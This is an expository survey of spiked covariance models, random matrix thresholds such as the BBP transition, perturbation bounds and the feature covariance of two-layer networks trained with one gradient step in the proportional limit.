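# Spiked covariance and bulk-plus-spike decompositions of feature covariance in high-dimensional learning theory

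## Wide networks, their feature covariance and the proportional limit

The feature covariance matrix of a neural network describes how its hidden units vary together over the data. While the weights are still random, most of the matrix's eigenvalues form one continuous mass. Training by gradient descent can separate a few eigenvalues from this mass, and their eigenvectors often help predict the labels. Theorists therefore split the matrix, and the weights behind it, into a few strong directions (the spike) and a random remainder (the bulk). Most of the exact results concern two-layer networks, and most date from 2022 or later.

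A two-layer network with N hidden units maps an input x with d coordinates to

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

The vectors wⱼ are the rows of the N × d first-layer weight matrix W, and the numbers aⱼ are the readout weights. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU, which is max(0, z). For n inputs, stored as the rows of a matrix X, the first layer produces the n × N feature matrix F = σ(XWᵀ), with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. The empirical feature covariance is the N × N matrix FᵀF/n. Its population version averages over the input distribution instead of the n samples. Strictly, these are second-moment matrices because the mean is not subtracted, but they equal covariance matrices when the features average to zero.

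Many papers work instead with the conjugate kernel FFᵀ/N, an n × n matrix that compares pairs of inputs rather than pairs of hidden units. Its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the empirical feature covariance up to a constant factor, so results about the nonzero eigenvalues of one matrix also apply to the other after rescaling. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) also uses this standard equivalence.

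### Spikes, bulks and two norms

Suppose four hidden units have this population covariance:

```
2 1 1 1     1 0 0 0     1 1 1 1
1 2 1 1  =  0 1 0 0  +  1 1 1 1
1 1 2 1     0 0 1 0     1 1 1 1
1 1 1 2     0 0 0 1     1 1 1 1
```

The first matrix on the right is the identity, which is the bulk. The second is the spike, which has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The sum has eigenvalue 5 in the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), where all units rise and fall together, and eigenvalue 1 in the three directions perpendicular to it. Iain Johnstone introduced this spiked covariance model in 2001, and *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) extended its theory to features that pass through an activation.

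With many units, the spike is hard to see in the individual entries. If 1,000 units have the same structure, with one eigenvalue of 5 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, each off-diagonal entry shrinks to 0.004. An estimate from 4,000 samples has an error of about 0.016 in each entry, four times the entry's size. The spike is still visible in the eigenvalues. Sampling noise spreads the 999 eigenvalues of 1 over an interval from about 0.25 to 2.25, while the largest eigenvalue sits alone near 5.3. An eigenvalue that separates like this is called an outlier. A weaker spike may produce no outlier, because a spike must exceed a critical strength, the BBP threshold, for its eigenvalue to separate from the noise. In many papers, "spike" means both the added term and the visible eigenvalue, but using "spike" for the first and "outlier" for the second avoids some confusion.

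The operator norm and the Frobenius norm both measure the size of a matrix, but they can differ greatly in high dimensions. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, which equals its largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The 10,000 × 10,000 identity matrix multiplied by 0.1 stretches every vector by a factor of 0.1, so its operator norm is 0.1, but its Frobenius norm is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. A random matrix of the same size, with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and standard deviation 0.001, also has a Frobenius norm of about 10, and its operator norm is about 0.2. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix because it has only one nonzero singular value.

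This matters because adding a matrix Δ to another matrix moves no singular value by more than the operator norm of Δ. Random weights with N = d = 10,000 and entries of variance 1/d have singular values between 0 and about 2. Adding the random matrix just described shifts each of them by at most about 0.2, even though its Frobenius norm is 10. Adding a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm moves one singular value to about 10 and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged in the limit. So a remainder whose operator norm vanishes has a vanishing effect on every singular value, even if its Frobenius norm is large.

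### What grows, and how fast

The theory's asymptotic results depend on which quantities go to infinity. In the proportional limit, the input dimension d, the sample size n and the width N all grow with fixed ratios. Some papers call this the linear-width regime.

The older alternative sends N to infinity while n stays fixed. The conjugate kernel then converges to a fixed n × n matrix, and so does the neural tangent kernel, a related matrix that governs gradient descent on all the weights. Researchers call this regime lazy because the neural tangent kernel stays constant throughout training and the network fits the data without changing its features appreciably. With a linear activation, σ(z) = z, the conjugate kernel is X(WᵀW/N)Xᵀ. If the weights are independent with variance 1/d, the matrix (d/N)WᵀW tends to the identity as N grows with d held fixed, leaving only the inputs' inner products.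 If N is 4d instead, each entry of (d/N)WᵀW is still close to that of the identity, but its eigenvalues range from about 0.25 to 2.25 however large d becomes, because small errors in very many entries add up to an error in operator norm that does not vanish. Fan and Wang use this example to show that the linear-width spectrum has an extra noise component.

At the other extreme, N is much smaller than d. These narrow networks do learn features and have been studied extensively. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, object that this setting is often unrealistic because modern systems have far more parameters. They add that questions about how to scale the parameters appear only when the width is large. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, defend the proportional limit on similar grounds, because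 it keeps width and sample size comparable, as practitioners often do. Tractability is at least as good a reason to use this limit, since random matrix theory gives exact formulas for the effect of noise in an N × N covariance, even though that noise never averages out at fixed ratios.

### The target and its Hermite coefficients

Nearly all of this work assumes Gaussian inputs, x ~ N(0, I), whose coordinates are independent with variance one. Any structure then has to come from the labels. The usual choice is a single-index target,

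y = g(⟨w⋆, x⟩) + noise,

where w⋆ is an unknown unit vector and g a function of one variable. Of the d directions in the input only w⋆ matters, so, as Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, put it, learning features here means learning w⋆. One direction sounds restrictive. But Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, proved that a single gradient step on a number of samples proportional to d finds only one direction, even when the target depends on several.

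When w has unit length, ⟨w, x⟩ is a standard Gaussian variable z. That makes the Hermite polynomials the natural basis for both σ and g. The first four are

H₀ = 1, H₁ = z, H₂ = z² − 1, H₃ = z³ − 3z,

and any two different ones are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. One can write σ(z) = Σₖ cₖHₖ(z), with Hermite coefficients

cₖ = E[σ(z)Hₖ(z)]/k!.

The zeroth coefficient is the mean of σ(z). The first, c₁ = E[zσ(z)], measures the linear part of σ. By integration by parts, c₁ equals the average slope E[σ′(z)], which is easier to compute.

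For ReLU the slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z, so c₁ = 0.5. For tanh the slope is 1 − tanh²(z), and its Gaussian average, computed numerically, is about 0.606. Tanh is nearly linear on such inputs. Its variance is E[tanh²(z)] = 1 − 0.606 = 0.394, and the linear part accounts for 0.606² ≈ 0.367 of this, or 93 per cent. For ReLU, after subtracting the mean, the linear share is about 73 per cent. Most of the rest is quadratic, and a lemma in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) shows that every odd coefficient of ReLU from the third onward is zero.

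ReLU also has a nonzero mean, c₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. This adds c₀² ≈ 0.159 to every entry of the population second-moment matrix, as in the four-unit example, and with 1,000 units it produces an eigenvalue of roughly 159 that is unrelated to the target. Most papers avoid the problem by assuming c₀ = 0. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, list tanh, the sigmoid minus 1/2 and ReLU minus 1/√(2π) as activations that satisfy this assumption. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the other Hermite coefficients, because a constant is uncorrelated with every higher Hermite polynomial. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) gives this argument for ReLU.

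The information exponent of the target g is the index of its first nonzero Hermite coefficient after the constant, which is 1 for g = tanh and 2 for g(z) = z² − 1. Results about a single gradient step usually require exponent 1, because the useful rank-one part of the first gradient is proportional to the linear Hermite coefficients of both σ and g.

### One gradient step, then ridge regression

Real training updates all the weights together over many steps. The theory mostly studies a shorter procedure in two stages.

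It begins with random first-layer weights W₀, whose rows have length about one, and readout weights a of typical size 1/√N. With the extra factor 1/√N in front of the sum, the network's initial output is close to zero, so its error on each example is almost exactly the label. The readout then stays frozen while the first layer takes one gradient step on the squared error over n₀ samples:

W₁ = W₀ + ηG, where row j of G is (1/n₀) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) aⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ.

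In the second stage W₁ is fixed, and ridge regression fits new readout weights on n fresh samples. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared length of the solution. With the factor 1/√N absorbed into the readout, it gives

â = (FᵀF/n + λI)⁻¹ Fᵀy/n.

The empirical feature covariance appears inside the inverse, so changes in its spectrum affect the predictions. Without the first stage, W stays at W₀ and the procedure is a random features model. Under the usual assumptions, a property called Gaussian equivalence implies that such a model can do no better in the proportional limit than the best linear function of the inputs.

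The readout is fitted on fresh samples because, after the gradient step, W₁ depends on the data that produced it. Ba and colleagues note that reusing the same inputs would make the analysis much harder. With new inputs, one can hold W₁ fixed and treat the rows of F as independent draws from one distribution, as theorems about sample covariance matrices require. Moniri and colleagues say they split the data for theoretical convenience. Wang and colleagues interpret the first stage as pre-training and the second as fitting a new readout to the resulting features.

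That reading is fair for the readout but does not extend to every use of fresh data. When Moniri and Hassani added a second gradient step on the first layer, reusing the first batch let the network learn directions that it could not learn from a fresh batch. The number of first-stage samples also varies between papers. Ba and colleagues take n₀ proportional to d, while the main theorems of Dandi and colleagues (2024) need slightly more, at least d^(1+ε) for some ε > 0.

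### Converting step sizes

The papers report step sizes in units that differ by a factor of √N, and this makes their statements look contradictory. The plain gradient of the squared error inherits the factor 1/√N from the definition of f, so its operator norm shrinks like 1/√N. Ba and colleagues multiply it by √N first. The result is the matrix G above, with operator norm of order one, and η is the number in front of it. Other authors put the step size directly in front of the plain gradient. The conversion is

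plain step size = η√N,

and since N is proportional to d, a constant η is a plain step of order √d, while η of order √N is a plain step of order d.

*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions in one paragraph. It describes the small-step result of Ba and colleagues with a constant step size and the large-step result with a step size of order d. The step sizes in the two regimes actually differ by a factor of √d, not the factor of d that a literal reading suggests.

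The table expresses η as N^α. The papers in its last two rows use different conventions. Moniri and Hassani use an unscaled gradient, but their network has no factor 1/√N, so their step size equals η. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, use the plain step and call its exponent ζ, whereas Dandi and colleagues (2024) use ζ for α when describing intermediate step sizes.

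| Source | Step size as written | Exponent α | Plain step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, small step | constant | 0 | √d |
| Ba and colleagues, large step | √N | 1/2 | d |
| Wang and colleagues | constant | 0 | √d |
| Moniri and colleagues | n^α, 0 < α < 1/2 | α | d^(1/2+α) |
| Dandi and colleagues (2023) | N | 1/2 | d |
| Cui and colleagues | d | 1/2 | d |
| Dandi and colleagues (2024) | d | 1/2 | d |
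| Moniri and Hassani | N^α, 0 ≤ α < 1/2 | α | d^(1/2+α) |
| Lobo and colleagues | d^ζ, 1/2 ≤ ζ < 1 | ζ − 1/2 | d^ζ |

Ba and colleagues show that W₀ has operator norm of order one and Frobenius norm of order √d, while G, being close to rank one, has both norms of order one. At α = 0 the update matches W₀ in operator norm but is negligible in Frobenius norm, so the largest singular value may change but each hidden unit's weights barely do. If η tends to zero, the test error after ridge regression does not change. At α = 1/2 the update matches W₀ in Frobenius norm. Each row of G has length of order 1/√N, so multiplying by √N changes each unit's weights, and its output on a typical input, by an amount comparable to the initial value. This is the maximal update scaling, and with larger steps the inputs to the activation grow without bound as the network widens.

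## When a spike stands out from a random bulk

Let x be a Gaussian vector with d coordinates, mean zero and covariance

Σ = I + ℓvvᵀ,

where v is an unknown unit vector and ℓ > 0 is the strength of the spike, so that the largest eigenvalue is 1 + ℓ and the others are 1. The sample covariance S is the average of xxᵀ over n independent samples. If d stays fixed while n grows, S converges to Σ and even a very weak spike eventually shows. In the proportional limit S does not converge to Σ in operator norm, and whether the spike shows depends on ℓ and on the ratio γ = d/n. For a feature covariance the coordinates are the N hidden units, so the ratio becomes N/n.

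Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, proposed this model, with any fixed number of spikes, because a few sample eigenvalues often lie far above the rest in real data. One of his examples had 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each reduced to 256 numbers. Three sample eigenvalues were clearly separate from the rest, and most of the others followed the distribution that pure noise would give. A few large population eigenvalues do not pull up the sample eigenvalues below them. With r spikes, the (r + 1)st sample eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in d − r dimensions. Johnstone used this to build a conservative test for further structure. The fourth eigenvalue of the speech data was 3,447, while the 99th percentile under noise was about 1,768, so the three obvious outliers did not account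 for all the structure in the data.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Johnstone showed how far sampling noise alone can spread the eigenvalues: he drew ten samples of ten independent standard Gaussian variables and got eigenvalues from 3.07 down to 0.003. Marchenko and Pastur had found the limiting distribution in 1967. As d and n grow with d/n → γ, the histogram of the eigenvalues converges to the density

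p(t) = √((t₊ − t)(t − t₋)) / (2πγt) for t₋ ≤ t ≤ t₊,

with edges t₋ = (1 − √γ)² and t₊ = (1 + √γ)². If γ > 1 there are fewer samples than dimensions, and a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero.

For γ = 0.5 (two samples per dimension), the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.086 to 2.914. The interval shrinks to the point 1 only if γ tends to zero. The largest eigenvalue converges to t₊, but this needs a separate proof because one eigenvalue out of d could lie anywhere without affecting the histogram.

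### The BBP transition

Now add the spike back. Let v̂ be the unit eigenvector of S for its largest eigenvalue. If ℓ > √γ, then in the proportional limit

largest eigenvalue of S → (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ),

⟨v̂, v⟩² → (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ).

If ℓ ≤ √γ, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge t₊ and the squared overlap ⟨v̂, v⟩² converges to zero. For γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.707, and the formulas give these values:

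| ℓ | Population eigenvalue | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.914 (no outlier) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.60 | 0.89 |

The outlier always exceeds the population eigenvalue by γ + γ/ℓ, which stays above γ however strong the spike is. The direction is also wrong. At ℓ = 2, a squared overlap of 0.70 puts v̂ about 33 degrees from v, and this angle does not shrink as d and n grow together. At ℓ = 0.5, the largest sample eigenvalue is nearly twice the population value, but it is entirely noise. An outlier appears only when n > d/ℓ², so a spike of this strength needs more than 4d samples, and the table uses only 2d.

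In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved the eigenvalue part for complex Gaussian data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. They also found that the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on a scale of n^(−2/3) below the threshold and n^(−1/2) above it. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein then derived the limits of the sample eigenvalues in Johnstone's model. Later work extended much of this theory beyond Gaussian data, and Johnstone and Paul (2018) review it in *PCA in High Dimensions*.

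Johnstone and Paul report that a likelihood-ratio test using all the eigenvalues does better than chance at detecting a spike below the threshold, even though the largest eigenvalue alone is asymptotically useless for this. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue contains no information about v in the limit.

### Where the threshold comes from

Baik and colleagues remarked that their critical value came out of the details of the computation and that they had no intuitive reason for it. In *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) gave a much clearer argument, which reduces a d × d determinant to a single equation.

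Let M be the sample covariance of pure noise. Then S = Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as MΣ = M + ℓMvvᵀ. For any number z that is not an eigenvalue of M,

det(zI − MΣ) = det(zI − M) · (1 − ℓ vᵀ(zI − M)⁻¹Mv).

The matrix (zI − M)⁻¹ is the resolvent of M. The last factor is a scalar because the spike has rank one, and det(I − pqᵀ) = 1 − qᵀp for any vectors p and q. So z is an eigenvalue of S, and not of M, exactly when

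vᵀ(zI − M)⁻¹Mv = 1/ℓ.

In the basis of eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues t₁, …, t_d, the left side is the sum of vₖ²tₖ/(z − tₖ), where vₖ is the kth coordinate of v in that basis. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so each vₖ² is about 1/d on average and the sum converges to

T(z) = ∫ t/(z − t) p(t) dt.

To the right of the bulk, T decreases from T(t₊) to zero, so the equation T(z) = 1/ℓ has a solution there only if 1/ℓ < T(t₊). For the Marchenko–Pastur density, T(t₊) = 1/√γ, and the condition becomes ℓ > √γ. Solving for z then gives the outlier's position, (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

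The threshold exists because the bulk density p(t) vanishes at the edge t₊. Near the edge it falls like √(t₊ − t), which is fast enough to keep T(t₊) finite even though t/(t₊ − t) diverges as t approaches t₊. If the density did not vanish at the edge, T(t₊) would be infinite and every spike, however weak, would produce an outlier.

For the eigenvector, Johnstone and Paul use coordinates in which v is the first axis and the other axes diagonalise the sample covariance of the remaining noise. Up to its length, the top eigenvector is then

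(1, q₂/(z − t₂), …, q_d/(z − t_d)),

where z is the outlier, the tₖ are now the eigenvalues of that remaining noise, and qₖ is the sample covariance between the v coordinate and the kth noise coordinate. Given the noise, qₖ has mean zero and variance (1 + ℓ)tₖ/n. Each entry after the first is therefore tiny, but there are d − 1 of them, and their squares add up to

(1 + ℓ)γ ∫ t/(z − t)² p(t) dt = −(1 + ℓ)γT′(z).

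Differentiating T(z) = 1/ℓ with respect to ℓ gives −T′(z) = 1/(ℓ² − γ). The squared overlap is the reciprocal of one plus the sum of squares, which simplifies to the formula above. At γ = 0.5 and ℓ = 2, the sum is 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.43, so the squared overlap is 1/1.43 ≈ 0.70. As ℓ falls towards √γ, the sum diverges and the overlap goes smoothly to zero.

### When the bulk is not the identity

The feature covariance of a random network does not have an identity bulk, and its threshold changes accordingly. Yin and Zhou (2026), in *Inference for Spiked Eigenstructure under Generalized Covariance and Correlation Models*, work with a bulk whose population eigenvalues follow any limiting distribution H. A population eigenvalue s outside the support of H produces an outlier at

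s(1 + γ ∫ t/(s − t) dH(t)), provided that γ ∫ t²/(s − t)² dH(t) < 1.

If H puts all its mass at 1 and s = 1 + ℓ, both expressions reduce to the earlier ones.

The shape of the bulk can determine whether a spike produces an outlier. If γ is again 0.5, but half the bulk eigenvalues are 0.5 and half are 1.5, their average is still 1. The smallest population eigenvalue that produces an outlier nevertheless rises from about 1.71 for an identity bulk to about 2.26, so a population eigenvalue of 2 no longer produces one. Comparing a spike with the bulk average is not enough because the bulk eigenvalues nearest the spike have by far the greatest effect.

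### A random matrix plus a rank-one term

For the weights of a network, which form a rectangular matrix, the corresponding result concerns singular values. Let W₀ be an N × d matrix with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, and add the rank-one matrix θuvᵀ. Here u is a unit vector with one coordinate per hidden unit, v is a unit vector with one coordinate per input dimension, and θ > 0 is the strength. Write κ = N/d. The singular values of W₀ fill an interval whose upper edge is 1 + √κ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that an outlier appears if and only if θ > κ^(1/4). It then converges to

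√((1 + θ²)(κ + θ²)) / θ,

and the squared overlaps of the top singular vectors û and v̂ with the true ones converge to

⟨û, u⟩² → 1 − κ(1 + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + κ)),

⟨v̂, v⟩² → 1 − (κ + θ²) / (θ²(θ² + 1)).

The proof uses the same steps as before, except that the determinant is now 2 × 2 because the left and right vectors each contribute a row and a column.

Johnstone's model is a special case. A Gaussian sample with covariance I + ℓvvᵀ has the same distribution as √ℓ·gv plus standard Gaussian noise, where g is a standard Gaussian variable independent of the noise. Stacking n such samples gives a noise matrix plus a rank-one matrix, and after division by √n the rank-one matrix has strength θ = √ℓ. Squaring the outlying singular value then recovers (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

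For a square matrix, κ = 1, the threshold is θ = 1, the outlier singular value is θ + 1/θ, and both squared overlaps equal 1 − 1/θ². So θ = 2 gives an outlier at 2.5, above a bulk that ends at 2, with squared overlaps of 0.75. With twice as many hidden units as input dimensions and the same θ, the bulk ends at 2.41 and the outlier is at 2.74. The squared overlap is then 0.70 for the input direction v but only 0.58 for u, because u is longer and noise enters through more coordinates. In a wide layer, the direction in input space can therefore be recovered more accurately than the pattern across hidden units.

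The threshold again depends on the edge of the bulk. If W₀ is a random orthogonal matrix, all its singular values equal 1. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that in this case every θ > 0 moves one of them to (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2.

These formulas require the rank-one term to be independent of the noise and, roughly, the directions of one to be random relative to those of the other. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the initial weights, so the formulas cannot be applied to trained weights without further argument.

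### Why the remainder needs an operator-norm bound

A gradient step adds a rank-one term and a remainder Δ. The formulas above still describe the result if the operator norm of Δ is small enough.

For eigenvalues this follows from Weyl's inequality, the counterpart of the earlier bound on singular values. For symmetric matrices A and Δ, and for every k,

|λₖ(A + Δ) − λₖ(A)| ≤ ‖Δ‖op,

where λₖ is the kth largest eigenvalue and ‖Δ‖op is the operator norm. The reason is that xᵀΔx lies between −‖Δ‖op and ‖Δ‖op for every unit vector x, and the eigenvalues of A are maxima and minima of xᵀAx over suitable sets of unit vectors. With γ = 0.5 and ℓ = 2, the gap between the outlier at 3.75 and the bulk edge at 2.914 is 0.836. A remainder with operator norm below 0.418 cannot close this gap, because neither side can move by half of it.

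A perturbation whose Frobenius norm is small only relative to that of S carries no such guarantee. For example, subtracting 0.836·v̂v̂ᵀ from S moves the outlier exactly to the bulk edge, although the Frobenius norm of this perturbation is only 0.836, compared with about 122 for S when d = 10,000. Requiring the perturbation's Frobenius norm to vanish would be safe but stricter than necessary.

Directions need more than a small perturbation, because an eigenvector is only stable if its eigenvalue is far from the others. Davis and Kahan bounded the rotation by the size of the perturbation divided by the gap. Their bound, as statisticians usually state it, mixes eigenvalues of the original and the perturbed matrix. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that uses only the gap in the original matrix:

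sin ∠(v̂, v) ≤ 2‖Δ‖op / gap.

Here v and v̂ are corresponding eigenvectors of A and A + Δ, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvalue of v to the nearest other eigenvalue of A. In the running example, a remainder of operator norm 0.1 turns the top eigenvector of S by at most about 14 degrees. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced, as a two-dimensional case of their example shows. It starts with eigenvalues 3 and 1 on the two coordinate axes and replaces them with 2 − ε and 2, for a small ε > 0. The change has operator norm 1 + ε, barely more than half the gap, but it moves the top eigenvector from the first axis to the second.

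Wedin's theorem extends the bound to singular vectors of rectangular matrices, and so to network weights. In the form given in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), it assumes that ‖Δ‖op is smaller than the gap σ₁ − σ₂ between the top two singular values. Then, once their signs agree, neither the left nor the right top singular vector moves by more than

√2 · max(‖Δᵀu‖, ‖Δv‖) / (σ₁ − σ₂ − ‖Δ‖op),

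where u and v are the top singular vectors before the perturbation. The numerator involves only what Δ does to these two vectors, so it can be much smaller than ‖Δ‖op, but the operator norm still appears in the condition and in the denominator. For the square weight matrix with θ = 2 the gap is 0.5, and a remainder of operator norm 0.05 moves each vector by at most 0.16. Wedin's theorem gives one bound for both sides. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) has separate bounds for the left and right vectors, which can help when N and d are very different.

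Treating the sampling noise S − Σ as a perturbation, instead of using random matrix theory, fails in the proportional limit. At γ = 0.5 the operator norm of S − Σ is at least about 1.91, because the noise alone raises the top of the bulk from 1 to 2.91. For ℓ = 2 the bound of Yu and colleagues on the sine is then at least 1.91, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The squared overlap is in fact 0.70. Their bound is loose here because it has to cover the worst perturbation of a given size. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) explains that random noise is very unlikely to interact with a low-rank signal in that worst way, which makes much better bounds possible. Proofs about trained features therefore tend to combine exact formulas for the random bulk and the spike with worst-case bounds for the remainder, whose dependence on the weights and data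 is harder to describe.

### Outliers and the limiting histogram

The histogram of all the eigenvalues is far less sensitive than the outliers. Suppose P is a symmetric matrix of rank r. The interlacing inequalities state that

λₖ₊ᵣ(A) ≤ λₖ(A + P) ≤ λₖ₋ᵣ(A),

whenever these indices exist. Adding P therefore changes the number of eigenvalues above any given level by at most r. As a share of all d eigenvalues this is r/d, which tends to zero if r is fixed. The strength of P does not matter: a spike of strength 2 and a spike of strength 2,000 leave the same limiting histogram.

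A remainder of full rank also leaves the limiting histogram alone if its Frobenius norm is small after division by √d. This follows from the Wielandt–Hoffman theorem, which Yu and colleagues use in their proof. It bounds the sum of the squared shifts of the eigenvalues by the squared Frobenius norm, so that

(1/d) Σₖ (λₖ(A + Δ) − λₖ(A))² ≤ ‖Δ‖F²/d.

If the right side tends to zero, all but a vanishing share of the eigenvalues move by a vanishing amount, but there can still be many exceptions. With d = 10,000, let Δ have 100 eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to zero. Its Frobenius norm is 10, or 0.1 after dividing by √d. Adding Δ to the identity matrix moves 100 eigenvalues from 1 to 2, only 1 per cent of the histogram. If the number of moved eigenvalues grows like √d, their share vanishes while the number of outliers goes to infinity.

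So the statement that training leaves the bulk unchanged can mean either that the remainder vanishes in operator norm or only that the limiting histogram stays the same. In the first case, the remainder does not affect the limiting histogram, the outliers or their directions, provided the outliers stay a fixed distance from the bulk. In the second, the matrix may have gained any fixed number of outliers, or even a slowly growing number. If a trained network's eigenvalue histogram matches the one at initialisation, that is evidence only for the second, weaker statement. With 10,000 eigenvalues, a single outlier accounts for 0.01 per cent of the histogram's area and is easy to miss unless one looks at the largest eigenvalues separately.

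## The feature covariance before training

Before any gradient step, the population feature covariance is close to a multiple of WWᵀ plus a multiple of the identity. Most analyses of training start from this formula and then add a spike to W. But some activations and inputs produce outliers even in an untrained network, and these have to be distinguished from those that training creates.

### Why random features look linear

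Let C = E[σ(Wx)σ(Wx)ᵀ] be the population feature covariance, and suppose for now that each row of W has length exactly one. Then ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ and ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. For two such variables u and v with correlation ρ, E[Hₖ(u)Hₖ(v)] = k!ρᵏ, and Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Expanding σ for both units gives

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ k! cₖ² ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ᵏ.

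Assume c₀ = 0. On the diagonal every inner product is 1, so the sum is the whole variance of σ(z). Off the diagonal the inner products are small, and higher powers of them are much smaller. With N = d = 10,000, a typical inner product is 0.01 and its cube is 0.000001. The off-diagonal cubes together form a matrix with Frobenius norm of only about 0.04, and this falls like 1/√d. The first powers cannot be dropped in the same way, because WWᵀ has eigenvalues between 0 and 4. If the quadratic term is absent, what remains is

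C ≈ μ₁²WWᵀ + μ₂²I, with μ₁ = c₁ and μ₂² = E[σ(z)²] − μ₁².

The terms of degree above one therefore add their variance to the diagonal and almost nothing to the off-diagonal entries. For tanh, μ₁² is about 0.367 and μ₂² is about 0.027, so at N = d the eigenvalues of C range from about 0.03 to 1.5. At N = 2d, half of the eigenvalues equal μ₂² in this approximation, because WWᵀ has rank d.

The quadratic term is different because squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Each off-diagonal square averages only 1/d, but together they produce an eigenvalue of about N/d on the vector with equal entries. So C contains an extra rank-one term of strength 2c₂²N/d, which does not vanish in the proportional limit. Odd activations such as tanh have c₂ = 0 and do not produce this term.

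Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the approximation in operator norm for odd activations with three bounded derivatives. Suppose that every squared row length of W is within τ/√N of 1 and every inner product of two different rows is within τ/√N of 0. Then

‖C − μ₁²WWᵀ − μ₂²I‖op ≤ (1 + τ³ + ‖W‖op⁴) · polylog(N)/√N,

where polylog(N) is a power of log N up to constants. Independent Gaussian rows satisfy the condition with τ = (log N)² with probability close to one, so the error vanishes almost as fast as 1/√N.

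Their proof goes entry by entry. For two different units, they write ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ as a small multiple of ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ plus an independent Gaussian variable, and expand σ in the small multiple. The terms of order zero and two vanish because σ is odd. The first-order term gives μ₁²⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, and the remainder is of order N^(−3/2) up to logarithms. Over N² entries, these remainders have a Frobenius norm of order N^(−1/2), which also bounds their operator norm. The diagonal needs a separate correction because Gaussian rows don't have length exactly one. Each diagonal entry is off by roughly 1/√d, which is negligible in operator norm, but N errors of this size typically have a Frobenius norm of order one. The approximation therefore holds in operator norm and generally fails in Frobenius norm.

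### Gaussian equivalence and the limit on what random features learn

The vector μ₁Wx + μ₂ξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise independent of x, has exactly the covariance μ₁²WWᵀ + μ₂²I. Gaussian equivalence is the stronger claim that replacing the features σ(Wx) with this vector leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit. Matching covariances are not enough to prove this, since σ(Wx) is not Gaussian and the fitted readout depends on the features in a complicated way.

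Hu and Lu settled the question for Gaussian W and single-index labels, allowing any sufficiently smooth convex loss with a strongly convex penalty. They replace the nonlinear features with the Gaussian ones one sample at a time. To measure the effect of one swap, they compare the fits before and after it with a third fit that leaves the sample out. Because the third fit's readout is independent of that sample, its output on σ(Wx) is nearly Gaussian, jointly with ⟨w⋆, x⟩, by a central limit theorem that requires that no single readout weight be too large. Each swap changes the average training loss by about N^(−3/2) up to logarithms, so with n proportional to N, the total change is about N^(−1/2).

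The proof requires an odd activation, but the result seems to hold more widely. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the two models had nearly the same error for tanh with a logistic loss and for ReLU with a squared loss.

The equivalent model makes plain what random features cannot do. Up to scaling, a readout a produces

μ₁⟨Wᵀa, x⟩ + μ₂⟨a, ξ⟩,

which is a linear function of x plus noise. Split the target f⋆ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder P>₁f⋆ that is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. No choice of a can reduce the error due to P>₁f⋆. Ba and colleagues combine earlier results into a lower bound that covers more than the conjugate kernel:

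min(R_CK, R_NTK, R_ker) ≥ ‖P>₁f⋆‖² + o(1) for every ridge penalty λ > 0.

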